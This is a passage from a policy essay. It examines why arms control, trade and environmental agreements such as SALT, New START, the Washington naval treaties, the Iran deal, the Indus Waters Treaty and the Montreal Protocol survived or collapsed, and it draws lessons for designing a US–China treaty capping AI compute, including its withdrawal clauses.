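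In May 1972 the Soviets had a chance to use linkage themselves. Two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the navy to mine the ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, hosted Nixon anyway, and they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

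Kissinger defended linkage in his memoirs, writing that a great power's actions in different places are connected whether or not diplomats connect them. He blamed officials, Congress and the press for pushing the government into SALT before it could get much in return. Supporters of arms control drew the opposite lesson, that Washington should have started talks sooner. While it delayed, it went on testing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. It began deploying them in 1970, and the 1972 agreements did not restrict them. A ban might have failed anyway, since both countries' armed forces wanted these weapons, but it would have been easier to achieve before the tests.

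Kissinger himself later argued for insulating arms control from other disputes. In January 1976 he went to Moscow for arms talks while Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in Angola. He told critics that limiting nuclear arms was not a favour to the Soviet Union that Washington could grant or withdraw as relations changed. Linkage had given him a reason to delay the talks in 1969, but by 1976 there were limits already in place that he had reason to protect.

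### Congress ties trade to emigration

In an October 1972 trade agreement, Nixon had also promised Moscow to lower tariffs on Soviet goods to the rates that applied to most other countries. Earlier that year, the Soviet government had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the SALT agreements, and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the trade bill denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

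Moscow quietly stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and Kissinger tried to satisfy Jackson with private assurances about emigration. In October 1974 Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. The Soviet government denied agreeing to any number. Congress passed the amendment that December, along with a tight ceiling on credits, and in January 1975 Moscow repudiated the trade agreement.

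Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to more than 50,000 in 1979, when Moscow hoped for a new arms treaty and better trade terms, then dropped to around 1,000 a year in the mid-1980s. Defenders of the Jackson–Vanik amendment can point to the abandoned exit tax and the rise in 1979, while critics can point to the two declines. Emigration followed the general state of US–Soviet relations more closely than it followed the law, which stayed the same throughout.

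The nuclear limits stayed in force after the trade agreement collapsed. Nixon and Brezhnev had pursued trade and arms control as parts of one policy of détente, but they put them in separate documents, and the interim agreement had no clause allowing Moscow to withdraw over tariffs. Governments that bargain over AI and trade together could also put them in separate agreements, and give no right to leave the AI agreement over a trade dispute.

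They would have more trouble copying the bargain itself, because Congress can add conditions after a president has made a promise and can be slow to remove them. The amendment applied to Russia until 2012, two decades after Moscow had stopped restricting emigration, although presidents waived its penalties.

### SALT II after Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

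Carter's government tried to keep the negotiations separate from Soviet interventions in Africa, but American opinion had hardened. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", a region where Soviet and Cuban forces had helped Ethiopia fight Somalia. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place.

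Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the limits as long as the other did. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty as "fatally flawed", but in office he promised not to undercut it. In 1985, when a new American missile submarine was about to push the United States over one of the limits, he had an older one dismantled. The Soviet Union also retired old missiles and submarines as it deployed new ones, but it never reduced its total to 2,250.

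By then the treaty had little time left, since it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. In May 1986 Reagan accused the Soviets of violations and said that he would no longer base American forces on the SALT limits. In November the air force equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles, which took the United States past the treaty's limit of 1,320.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept SALT II from entering into force, but the treaty retained most of its practical effect for almost seven years. Carter suspended grain sales to the Soviet Union and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, but he did not start building beyond the treaty's limits. If he had, the Soviets could have put more warheads on their large missiles.

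### New START and Ukraine

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It let each side inspect the other's bases. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

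Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year after he invaded Ukraine. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in the war. Russia also stopped sending the data the treaty required, and the United States began withholding its own. But Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits, and both governments later said they were doing so, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported.

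The war thus ended what remained of verification but left the limits in place. Putin had military reasons to treat the two differently. The inspectors came from a country that supplied weapons and intelligence to Russia's enemy, while the limits still gave Washington a reason not to add warheads. The war worsened the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe for Russia, even though the treaty had not changed.

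New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but Donald Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and wanted a new one that included China. China's ambassador for disarmament replied that his country would not join such talks "at this stage", because its arsenal was so much smaller. Some in Russia wanted to add Britain and France. Demands to add members can block an agreement just as demands to widen its scope can, because they make a limit between two willing states depend on a third that is unwilling.

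Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Höller (2026), in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*, notes that each side now has to rely on its own intelligence to judge what the other is doing. According to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, Russia's envoy in Geneva claimed in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, but conceded that it had not announced an increase in warheads. His account needs caution because he was blaming Washington for the treaty's end.

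Arms control has not recovered. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the line from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 summit that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no date for talks and that their statement did not mention an agreement to cut arsenals. RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026) reports that the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the meeting a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

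### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

A much more modest agreement from the 1972 Moscow summit, on incidents at sea, has outlasted both SALT treaties. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A captain who misread a dangerous manoeuvre could have started a battle that neither government wanted.

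Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships watching the other navy have to keep a safe distance and avoid hindering its formations. Commanders may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and pilots have to take great care when they approach. The agreement doesn't restrict how many ships either navy has or where they may sail. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans objected, so captains judge what distance is safe.

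The two navies run the agreement themselves. After an incident, they exchange information through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's embassies. Delegations led by admirals meet once a year, alternately in Washington and Moscow, to review the year's incidents, often with photographs and film. The officers know the rules of seamanship and want to keep their own crews safe. They can also settle a complaint without a public accusation.

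The yearly reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Politics still affected them. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry killed Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an authorised observation mission in East Germany. The Pentagon cancelled the social events planned for that year's review. The Soviets then postponed the meeting, which the navies held in November.

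The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, and neither government is known to have given it. Its rules have not prevented dangerous behaviour. In April 2016, for example, Russian jets flew very close to an American destroyer in the Baltic. It is unclear whether the yearly reviews have continued since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Other military contacts have partly recovered. On the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

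An AI incident channel run by engineers, as Triolo suggests, would resemble this agreement. But leaders may still interfere with a channel run by specialists. US and Chinese officers have also held regular talks on safety at sea since 1998, and China cancelled these and other military meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### Narrow or merely cheap?

These agreements might have lasted because they were narrow or because they required little of either side. Judging by what each side had to give up, the cases don't clearly separate the two explanations.

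| Limit | What it cost the parties | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Little, since they could test underground | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Giving up large missile defences, which neither could yet make reliable | The United States left in 2002 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Some freedom for captains and pilots | No known withdrawal |
| SALT II, 1979 | Little at first, because the limits were close to what both planned | Never ratified, largely observed until 1986 |
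| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destroying 2,692 missiles and building no more of the kind | Ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Modest cuts, and visits by inspectors | Suspended by Russia in 2023, expired in 2026 |

What each side had to give up explains much of this record. The two agreements that remain in force are among those that demand the least, and the ABM Treaty and SALT II lost American support when the United States wanted weapons they prohibited. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration said it needed defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, even though relations with Moscow were fairly good. A limit can therefore survive years of hostility and then end during a calm period because one side no longer finds it worth keeping.

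The INF Treaty is the main exception, since it was expensive and lasted more than thirty years. But its largest cost came at the start. Once the two countries had destroyed the missiles it banned, leaving would have saved them nothing, and they would have had to pay for new ones.

The INF talks failed at Reykjavik in 1986, and Gorbachev opened the way to a treaty in December 1987 by dropping his condition about SDI. The missiles were no less valuable to the Soviet Union by then, so a change in their value doesn't explain the success. This history therefore gives more support to separating issues as a way to reach an agreement than as a way to preserve one. The governments never brought a true grand bargain into force, so nobody knows whether a treaty that combined missile cuts with limits on SDI would have lasted longer because each side had more to lose, or collapsed at the first quarrel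 about space weapons.

Another explanation is that each side could check the other's compliance without its help. The two governments kept to numerical limits without a working treaty three times: after the interim agreement expired in 1977, after the Senate abandoned SALT II, and after Russia suspended New START. In the first two cases, satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and both sides had agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. This explanation fits the last case less well, because satellites can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. But each country had data from years of inspections, and a secret increase of a few hundred warheads would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals of about 4,000.

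Violations of a strict compute cap would be harder to detect than violations of nuclear arms limits, because small clusters are hard to find, and a single forbidden training run could be decisive. If the United States or China stopped inspections during a crisis over Taiwan, as Russia in effect did over Ukraine, a promise to keep to the cap would reassure the other side much less than Russia's promise to keep to New START's limits did.

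The cap would probably also require both governments to give up more over time, as SALT II did, because better algorithms would increase what they could gain from a training run above the limit. To copy the pattern of the INF Treaty, they would have to make most of their sacrifices at the start, for instance by dismantling large clusters and the factories that supply them. That would make the agreement slower and more expensive to leave, but also much harder to sign.

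## How other limited agreements and package deals held up under political strain

The naval powers of the 1920s brought a package deal into force, which Washington and Moscow never did. It combined limits on warships with a settlement of the powers' disputes in Asia, and it had ended within fifteen years. Agreements on one subject have also had mixed results. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down. Of two such agreements between India and Pakistan, one is suspended and the other still works. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has lasted since 1987.

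### The Washington treaties of 1921–22

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could barely afford. The Americans and the Japanese also distrusted each other over China and the Pacific islands. At a conference in Washington that ended in February 1922, these governments and several others concluded three main treaties:

- Under the Five-Power Treaty, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.
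- In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute. It replaced an alliance between Britain and Japan that had worried Washington.
- In the Nine-Power Treaty, the signatories promised to respect China's independence and territory and to keep its trade open to all of them.

Japan's navy objected to being limited to 60% of the American tonnage. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as large as the defender's. If Japan had 70%, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as large as Japan's, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times as large. The Americans insisted on 60%, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

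Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, overruled the naval officers who protested. Tadashi Nakatani of Teikyo University writes that Katō cited Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. Katō also obtained compensation in Article XIX of the Five-Power Treaty, which froze fortifications and naval bases on many American, British and Japanese islands in the Pacific. Without strong bases in Guam or the Philippines, the American fleet would have to fight more than 8,000 kilometres from Hawaii, so it couldn't use its full advantage at the start of a war.

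The United States gave up little by agreeing to the freeze. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes agreed to it because he believed Congress would never pay for large bases there in peacetime. He was probably right, since the House of Representatives was still refusing money for Guam's harbour in 1939.

Japan might have accepted the ratio in exchange for smaller concessions. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that Japanese moderates feared the cost of an arms race and that Katō wanted the American fleet to shrink. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60% if it had to.

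The limits on battleships held through the 1920s, although the navies began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't restrict. A 1930 conference in London closed most of that gap. Nakatani dates the Japanese navy's open challenge to the system from that conference. In November 1930, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the new limits.

In September 1931 the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria, in breach of the Nine-Power Treaty. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, replied in a public letter that the treaties depended on one another. He wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and its freedom to fortify Guam and the Philippines partly because of the promises about China. Stimson was hinting at enforcement linkage, but the United States didn't suspend the naval limits.

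The limits therefore outlasted the settlement in China by about five years. They ended because Japan's aims changed. As Japan sought to control more of China, war with the United States became more likely, and Japanese leaders found it harder to accept a smaller fleet. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and walked out of new talks in January 1936, when the other powers refused it equality. As Finke notes, one signatory's notice was enough to end the treaty for all. The ratios and the freeze on fortifications both expired at the end of 1936.

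The R Street Institute treats this as a warning that a treaty leaves honest countries constrained after a rival walks out. But Japan, which gave notice in 1934, remained bound until the end of 1936, when the other parties were freed too. The United States, Britain and France did accept limits on the size of individual ships in a new treaty, but it had escape clauses. The American fleet was also weak because, until 1934, Congress hadn't authorised one as large as the treaties allowed.

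### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years it would use only about 5,000 centrifuges to enrich uranium. It would also admit IAEA inspectors. The other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

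The negotiators deliberately left Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups in the region out of the nuclear deal. Iran refused to bargain over its missiles. Russia and China had backed sanctions against the nuclear programme but had little interest in punishing Iran for its alliances. American officials also said that the Gulf Arab states didn't want the United States to discuss the region with Iran without them, and that Iran would have demanded looser nuclear limits in return for promises on anything else. Barack Obama argued that Iran's conduct elsewhere made it more important to keep the country from getting a bomb. When critics wanted Iran to recognise Israel as part of the deal, he said this amounted to waiting for the regime to transform.

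At first, other disputes between the United States and Iran did little to disrupt the nuclear deal. The two countries supported opposite sides in Syria, and in January 2016 the United States imposed new sanctions over Iranian missile tests one day after lifting its nuclear sanctions. Iran complained but kept to the deal's limits.

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He complained that the main limits would expire, that the inspections were too weak, that the deal ignored missiles, and that Iran was spending its new income on armed groups. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year while European governments tried to save some of its trade, then exceeded them in steps. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

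Russia and Iran brought other disputes into the talks on reviving the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. In March 2022 Russia demanded a guarantee that sanctions over Ukraine wouldn't affect its trade with Iran. Iran wanted the United States to take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations. Neither demand concerned uranium enrichment, and the talks failed.

In August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" procedure. This would restore UN sanctions after thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

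A wider war began in February 2026. By mid-November Iran had kept inspectors out of its main enrichment sites for more than sixteen months, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA didn't know what had become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran's deputy foreign minister said the inspectors' request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. His suspicion is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since a report on what survived the bombing could also help plan the next attack. On 12 November a senior clerical body urged Iran's leaders to consider leaving the NPT, as The Insider's *AP* reported.

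On one reading, the deal failed because it was too narrow. Iran gained money and trade while the disputes that most angered Israel, the Gulf states and many members of Congress continued. Each missile test gave the deal's opponents a new argument. A wider agreement might have won over some of those opponents.

The other reading is that the United States changed its mind about the Iran nuclear deal. Iran was complying and the remaining parties wanted to continue, but Americans had elected a president who disliked the terms. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could withdraw without congressional approval.

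The second reading explains the timing better. It also accounts for the complaints about expiry dates and inspections, which concerned the nuclear programme itself. Longer and stricter nuclear limits might have answered those complaints, but adding other subjects would not have. Iran would also have had to agree to a wider deal. Two weeks after leaving the 2015 deal, the Trump administration issued twelve demands covering missiles and armed groups as well as enrichment, and Iran rejected them. That rejection doesn't show what Iran would have accepted in 2015 in return for a better offer made without the threat of new sanctions.

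The 2026 talks have been much wider. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a June memorandum that combined diluting Iran's enriched uranium with temporary sanctions relief and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil. The IAEA's head welcomed it as a starting point and offered to help with verification, according to Global Issues' *US-Iran deal* (2026). Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal* reported that by October Iran had shifted the discussion towards a regional security pact and a smaller American military presence. Supporters of the pact hoped it would make nuclear concessions easier.

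In November the uranium and the inspectors were still unresolved issues, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays an unconfirmed report of a new package. Iran would limit enrichment to 3.67%, as in the 2015 deal, and readmit inspectors in return for $6–9 billion of its frozen funds and an end to the American naval blockade. A long agenda has so far let Iran withhold inspections to trade for something else, but wartime negotiations are a poor test of what broader talks could achieve in peacetime.

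### Two agreements between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan kept the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 through their wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. The treaty, which the World Bank brokered, gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the use of three western ones, which carry about 80% of the total flow. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers within limits on their design. A joint commission exchanges data on the rivers and handles complaints.

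In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India put the Indus Waters Treaty in "abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism" (quoted in Khan, 2026, *The river in between*). The attack also led to four days of fighting in May.

The Indus Waters Treaty has no clause that lets one side leave, and lawyers don't recognise "abeyance" as a category. India has stopped attending the commission, sharing data and taking part in disputes. According to Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?*, it has not diverted the water, largely because it lacks the dams and canals to do so on a large scale.

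On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remained fully in force and that none of India's reasons justified suspending it. The judges also ordered India to limit construction at its Ratle dam until 90 days after a technical expert's decision, which they expected in July 2027 (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). India calls the court illegal and boycotted the case. In late September it rejected the ruling again, and its terms had not changed by October.

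The second agreement requires much less. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January they exchange lists of the sites covered. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that they did so in 2026, less than eight months after the fighting. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts this as the 35th exchange in a row. Pakistan had announced in April 2025 that it could suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, but it still handed over its list.

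| | Indus Waters Treaty | Nuclear lists |
|---|---|---|
| **What does it cost to comply?** | India must restrict the design of its dams | Almost nothing |
| **Who is hurt if cooperation stops?** | Mainly Pakistan, which is downstream | Both |
| **Can the other side respond in kind?** | No, because Pakistan doesn't control India's water | Yes, by withholding its own list |
| **Did either side want new terms?** | India had asked to renegotiate | Neither is known to have asked |

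The third row probably matters most. The water treaty gave India a way to hurt Pakistan without force when the Indian public was demanding a response. Pakistan irrigates most of its farmland from these rivers and couldn't retaliate by cutting off India's water. India would gain no similar advantage by withholding its list of reactors, because Pakistan could do the same and both would have more reason to fear an attack.

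India had asked for changes to the water treaty before the Pahalgam attack, arguing that conditions were very different from those of the 1950s. Indian officials say Pakistan never answered, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*. But the court found letters suggesting that Pakistan was willing to discuss changes, according to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive*. Either way, the attack gave India an occasion to suspend terms it already disliked.

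The unbroken series of lists is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. The lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are complete. Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) quotes SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, as finding that India struck Pakistani air and missile bases in May 2025 that probably had nuclear-related roles. The 1988 promise protects reactors, enrichment plants and stores of nuclear material, but whether it covers such bases is debatable.

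A compute cap between the United States and China would resemble the lists in that each side could answer a forbidden training run with one of its own. Chip supplies are more like the river. If the United States provided chips as part of a bargain, it could cut them off in a crisis over Taiwan, and China would have no equivalent supply to withhold. China could respond in kind by withholding rare earths, but only if the two governments treated chips and minerals together.

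### The Montreal Protocol

A 1985 framework convention on protecting the ozone layer committed its members mainly to research and left binding limits to later protocols. In 1987 governments adopted a protocol in Montreal to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. It originally required a reduction of about half by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this reduction into a ban and added other chemicals.

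The Montreal Protocol covers one subject, but its trade rules gave states outside it strong reasons to join. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members and stop buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as membership grew. However, a non-member could be exempted if it showed that it was meeting the limits. This exception kept the restrictions aimed at CFC use and made it harder to call them ordinary protectionism.

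Poorer countries objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage, and that a ban would raise the price of refrigeration just as people in China and India were starting to afford it. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990, after the United States dropped its objections, the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund would start with $160 million for three years and grow to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

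China and India were therefore able to bargain for compensation without bringing in tariffs, borders or arms sales. Donors paid for compliance with the protocol itself, so a later dispute over another issue gave them no contractual reason to stop. According to Finke, no country has withdrawn from the protocol.

The clearest recent strain came from cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply by 2019, during a trade war with the United States. Other countries could detect the breach without entering a Chinese factory, but they couldn't detect a small hidden cluster of AI chips remotely.

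Like the Montreal Protocol, O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* combines restrictions on outsiders with help for members. But the protocol's fund paid to replace CFCs with other chemicals, so every successful project reduced the danger to the ozone layer, while providing AI chips to members could increase the danger from AI.

The protocol also cost comparatively little. CFCs were a minor part of the world economy, and companies such as DuPont expected to sell the replacements. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States would be more than a hundred times the costs. In the earlier condition for signing, (*p* − *q*) × *D* was so much larger than *C* that the United States had reason to act even if many other countries did not. Few governments now believe the benefits of a compute cap would exceed its costs by enough to justify acting when many others do not.

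### How the choice of cases limits the lesson

All these agreements are famous, partly because they lasted unusually long or failed dramatically. They also all came from talks that ended in agreement, so they can't show how often talks collapse because the agenda is too long or leaves out what one side wants most.

The Washington treaties are the only package deal among these cases, and they ended in a decade when the League of Nations and much of world trade also collapsed. A treaty limited to battleships might have ended just as soon. The comparison between India and Pakistan's two agreements is better controlled, because the countries and the crisis were the same. But both agreements cover a single subject, so the difference in how they held up can't be due to scope.

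A different choice of examples would make package deals look more durable than limited agreements. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel combined the return of Sinai, limits on forces there, diplomatic relations and passage through the Suez Canal, with American aid to both sides. It has outlasted wars in Lebanon and Gaza. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 dealt only with greenhouse gases, yet the United States refused to ratify it and Canada withdrew.

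In three of these cases, dissatisfaction was visible before the agreement broke. Japanese naval officers protested against the ratio before Katō signed it, most Republicans in Congress opposed the Iran deal in 2015, and India formally asked to change the water treaty in 2023. Without such early evidence, it is nearly circular to say that an agreement broke because one party came to prefer having no agreement, since the usual evidence for that preference is that the party left. Negotiators of an AI cap could look for similar early opposition, such as a military or a political party that rejects the terms on the day of signing and has a realistic chance of taking power.

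## Which terms help a limited agreement last

Negotiators can't stop a later government from turning against an AI cap, but they can decide in advance how that government may leave the agreement, how much warning it must give and which complaints count as grounds for leaving. They can also decide how the cap will change as AI improves.

### How a state can lawfully leave

The default rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Negotiators can replace most of these rules with their own. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts at least thirteen articles on ending or leaving a treaty, which apply when states haven't agreed otherwise.

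Under Article 54, a state may leave if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may not leave under Article 56 unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

Under Article 60, if one party to a two-country treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose.

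Under this rule, an American tariff increase could entitle China to suspend a compute cap if one treaty contained both the cap and a tariff truce, but not if the cap had its own treaty. Even with separate treaties, China might have another argument, because international law sometimes lets an injured state temporarily stop meeting its obligations under one treaty to make the other side comply with a different one. Negotiators who wanted to protect the cap would have to rule this out in the treaty text.

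A treaty with many members could unravel faster. If one member commits a serious breach, the others must normally agree unanimously to end the treaty or suspend it for everyone. But any of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of all the rest. A compute cap probably meets this condition, since a single forbidden training run could leave every other member behind.

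Article 62 lets a state leave because of changed circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely example for an AI treaty is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. A trade war would hardly qualify, because it wouldn't alter what the cap requires. Better algorithms probably wouldn't either, because people drafting a cap today already expect them. Even if members broke off diplomatic relations completely, the cap would normally stay in force under Article 63.

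Article 44 is the most awkward default for a wider bargain. Under it, a state that uses a withdrawal clause must leave the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise, so it couldn't drop the trade chapter and keep the AI chapter. Negotiators could avoid this by giving each chapter its own withdrawal clause. Helfer (2010) adds in *Exiting Custom* that a departing state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect.

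### Leaving over "extraordinary events"

Arms control treaties often replace these defaults with a standard clause that lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter" of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention have this clause, and Article XV of the MIRI draft copies it.

The subject-matter requirement is meant to keep unrelated disputes from ending the treaty. Under an AI treaty with this clause, China could properly withdraw if a country outside the treaty was about to build superintelligence, but not over US arms sales to Taiwan or tariffs on Chinese goods.

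But the departing state decides for itself whether the events are extraordinary and related to the treaty. When North Korea left the NPT in 2003, it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, according to Finke. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but North Korea kept its programme. The clause didn't keep North Korea in the treaty, but it gave other governments a reason to call the exit illegitimate, which may have helped them agree on a response.

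The clause would be especially weak in a dispute over chips. China could plausibly argue that new American chip controls are related to the subject of a treaty on counting and inspecting chips. It could say the same about a crisis that cut off supplies from Taiwan. Negotiators could list events that don't justify leaving, although each side would want to keep its own main grievance off the list. They could also require a departing state to give reasons, as the NPT and the ABM Treaty do. Article XV of the MIRI draft requires only notice.

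The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stronger barrier to leaving. A member fighting a war when it tries to leave stays bound until the war ends. A similar term in an AI treaty would bind governments in the crisis when they would most want to leave. Nobody knows whether such a term would work, because no member has tried to leave the nuclear treaty and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

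### Two designs for an AI treaty

The MIRI draft and Finke's July 2026 proposal both allow withdrawal over extraordinary events. They differ on most other terms.

| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **How long does it last?** | Without limit | Five years, then until members meet agreed conditions for relaxing the cap |
| **What if members can't agree on changes?** | The existing cap stays | They can agree to a two-year extension, or the treaty ends |
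| **How much notice must a departing state give?** | 12 months | Four months |
| **What must it give up?** | Its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |
| **When do members review it?** | Every three years | When the five years end |

Scher and colleagues want to make leaving difficult because they fear that one departure would start a race. During the twelve-month notice period, the departing state would have to send its chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad under supervision or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face force if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these measures go further than the earlier withdrawal clauses they readily found.

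A government that believed its supreme interests were in danger would be unlikely to hand over its chips. It would have more reason to expel the inspectors and leave without notice. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea, but they mention stronger measures that states could add. For example, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or keep important AI hardware in third countries that could seize it. Without such measures, the exit terms would mostly burden a government honest enough to announce its withdrawal.

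Finke thinks it is hard to say today what would make further AI development safe. He would apply the cap from the start and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Governments would then have to agree to them, because some worry about AI more than others and might find the organisation too strict or too lax. He models this on the 1985 ozone convention, although that convention left the limits themselves for later.

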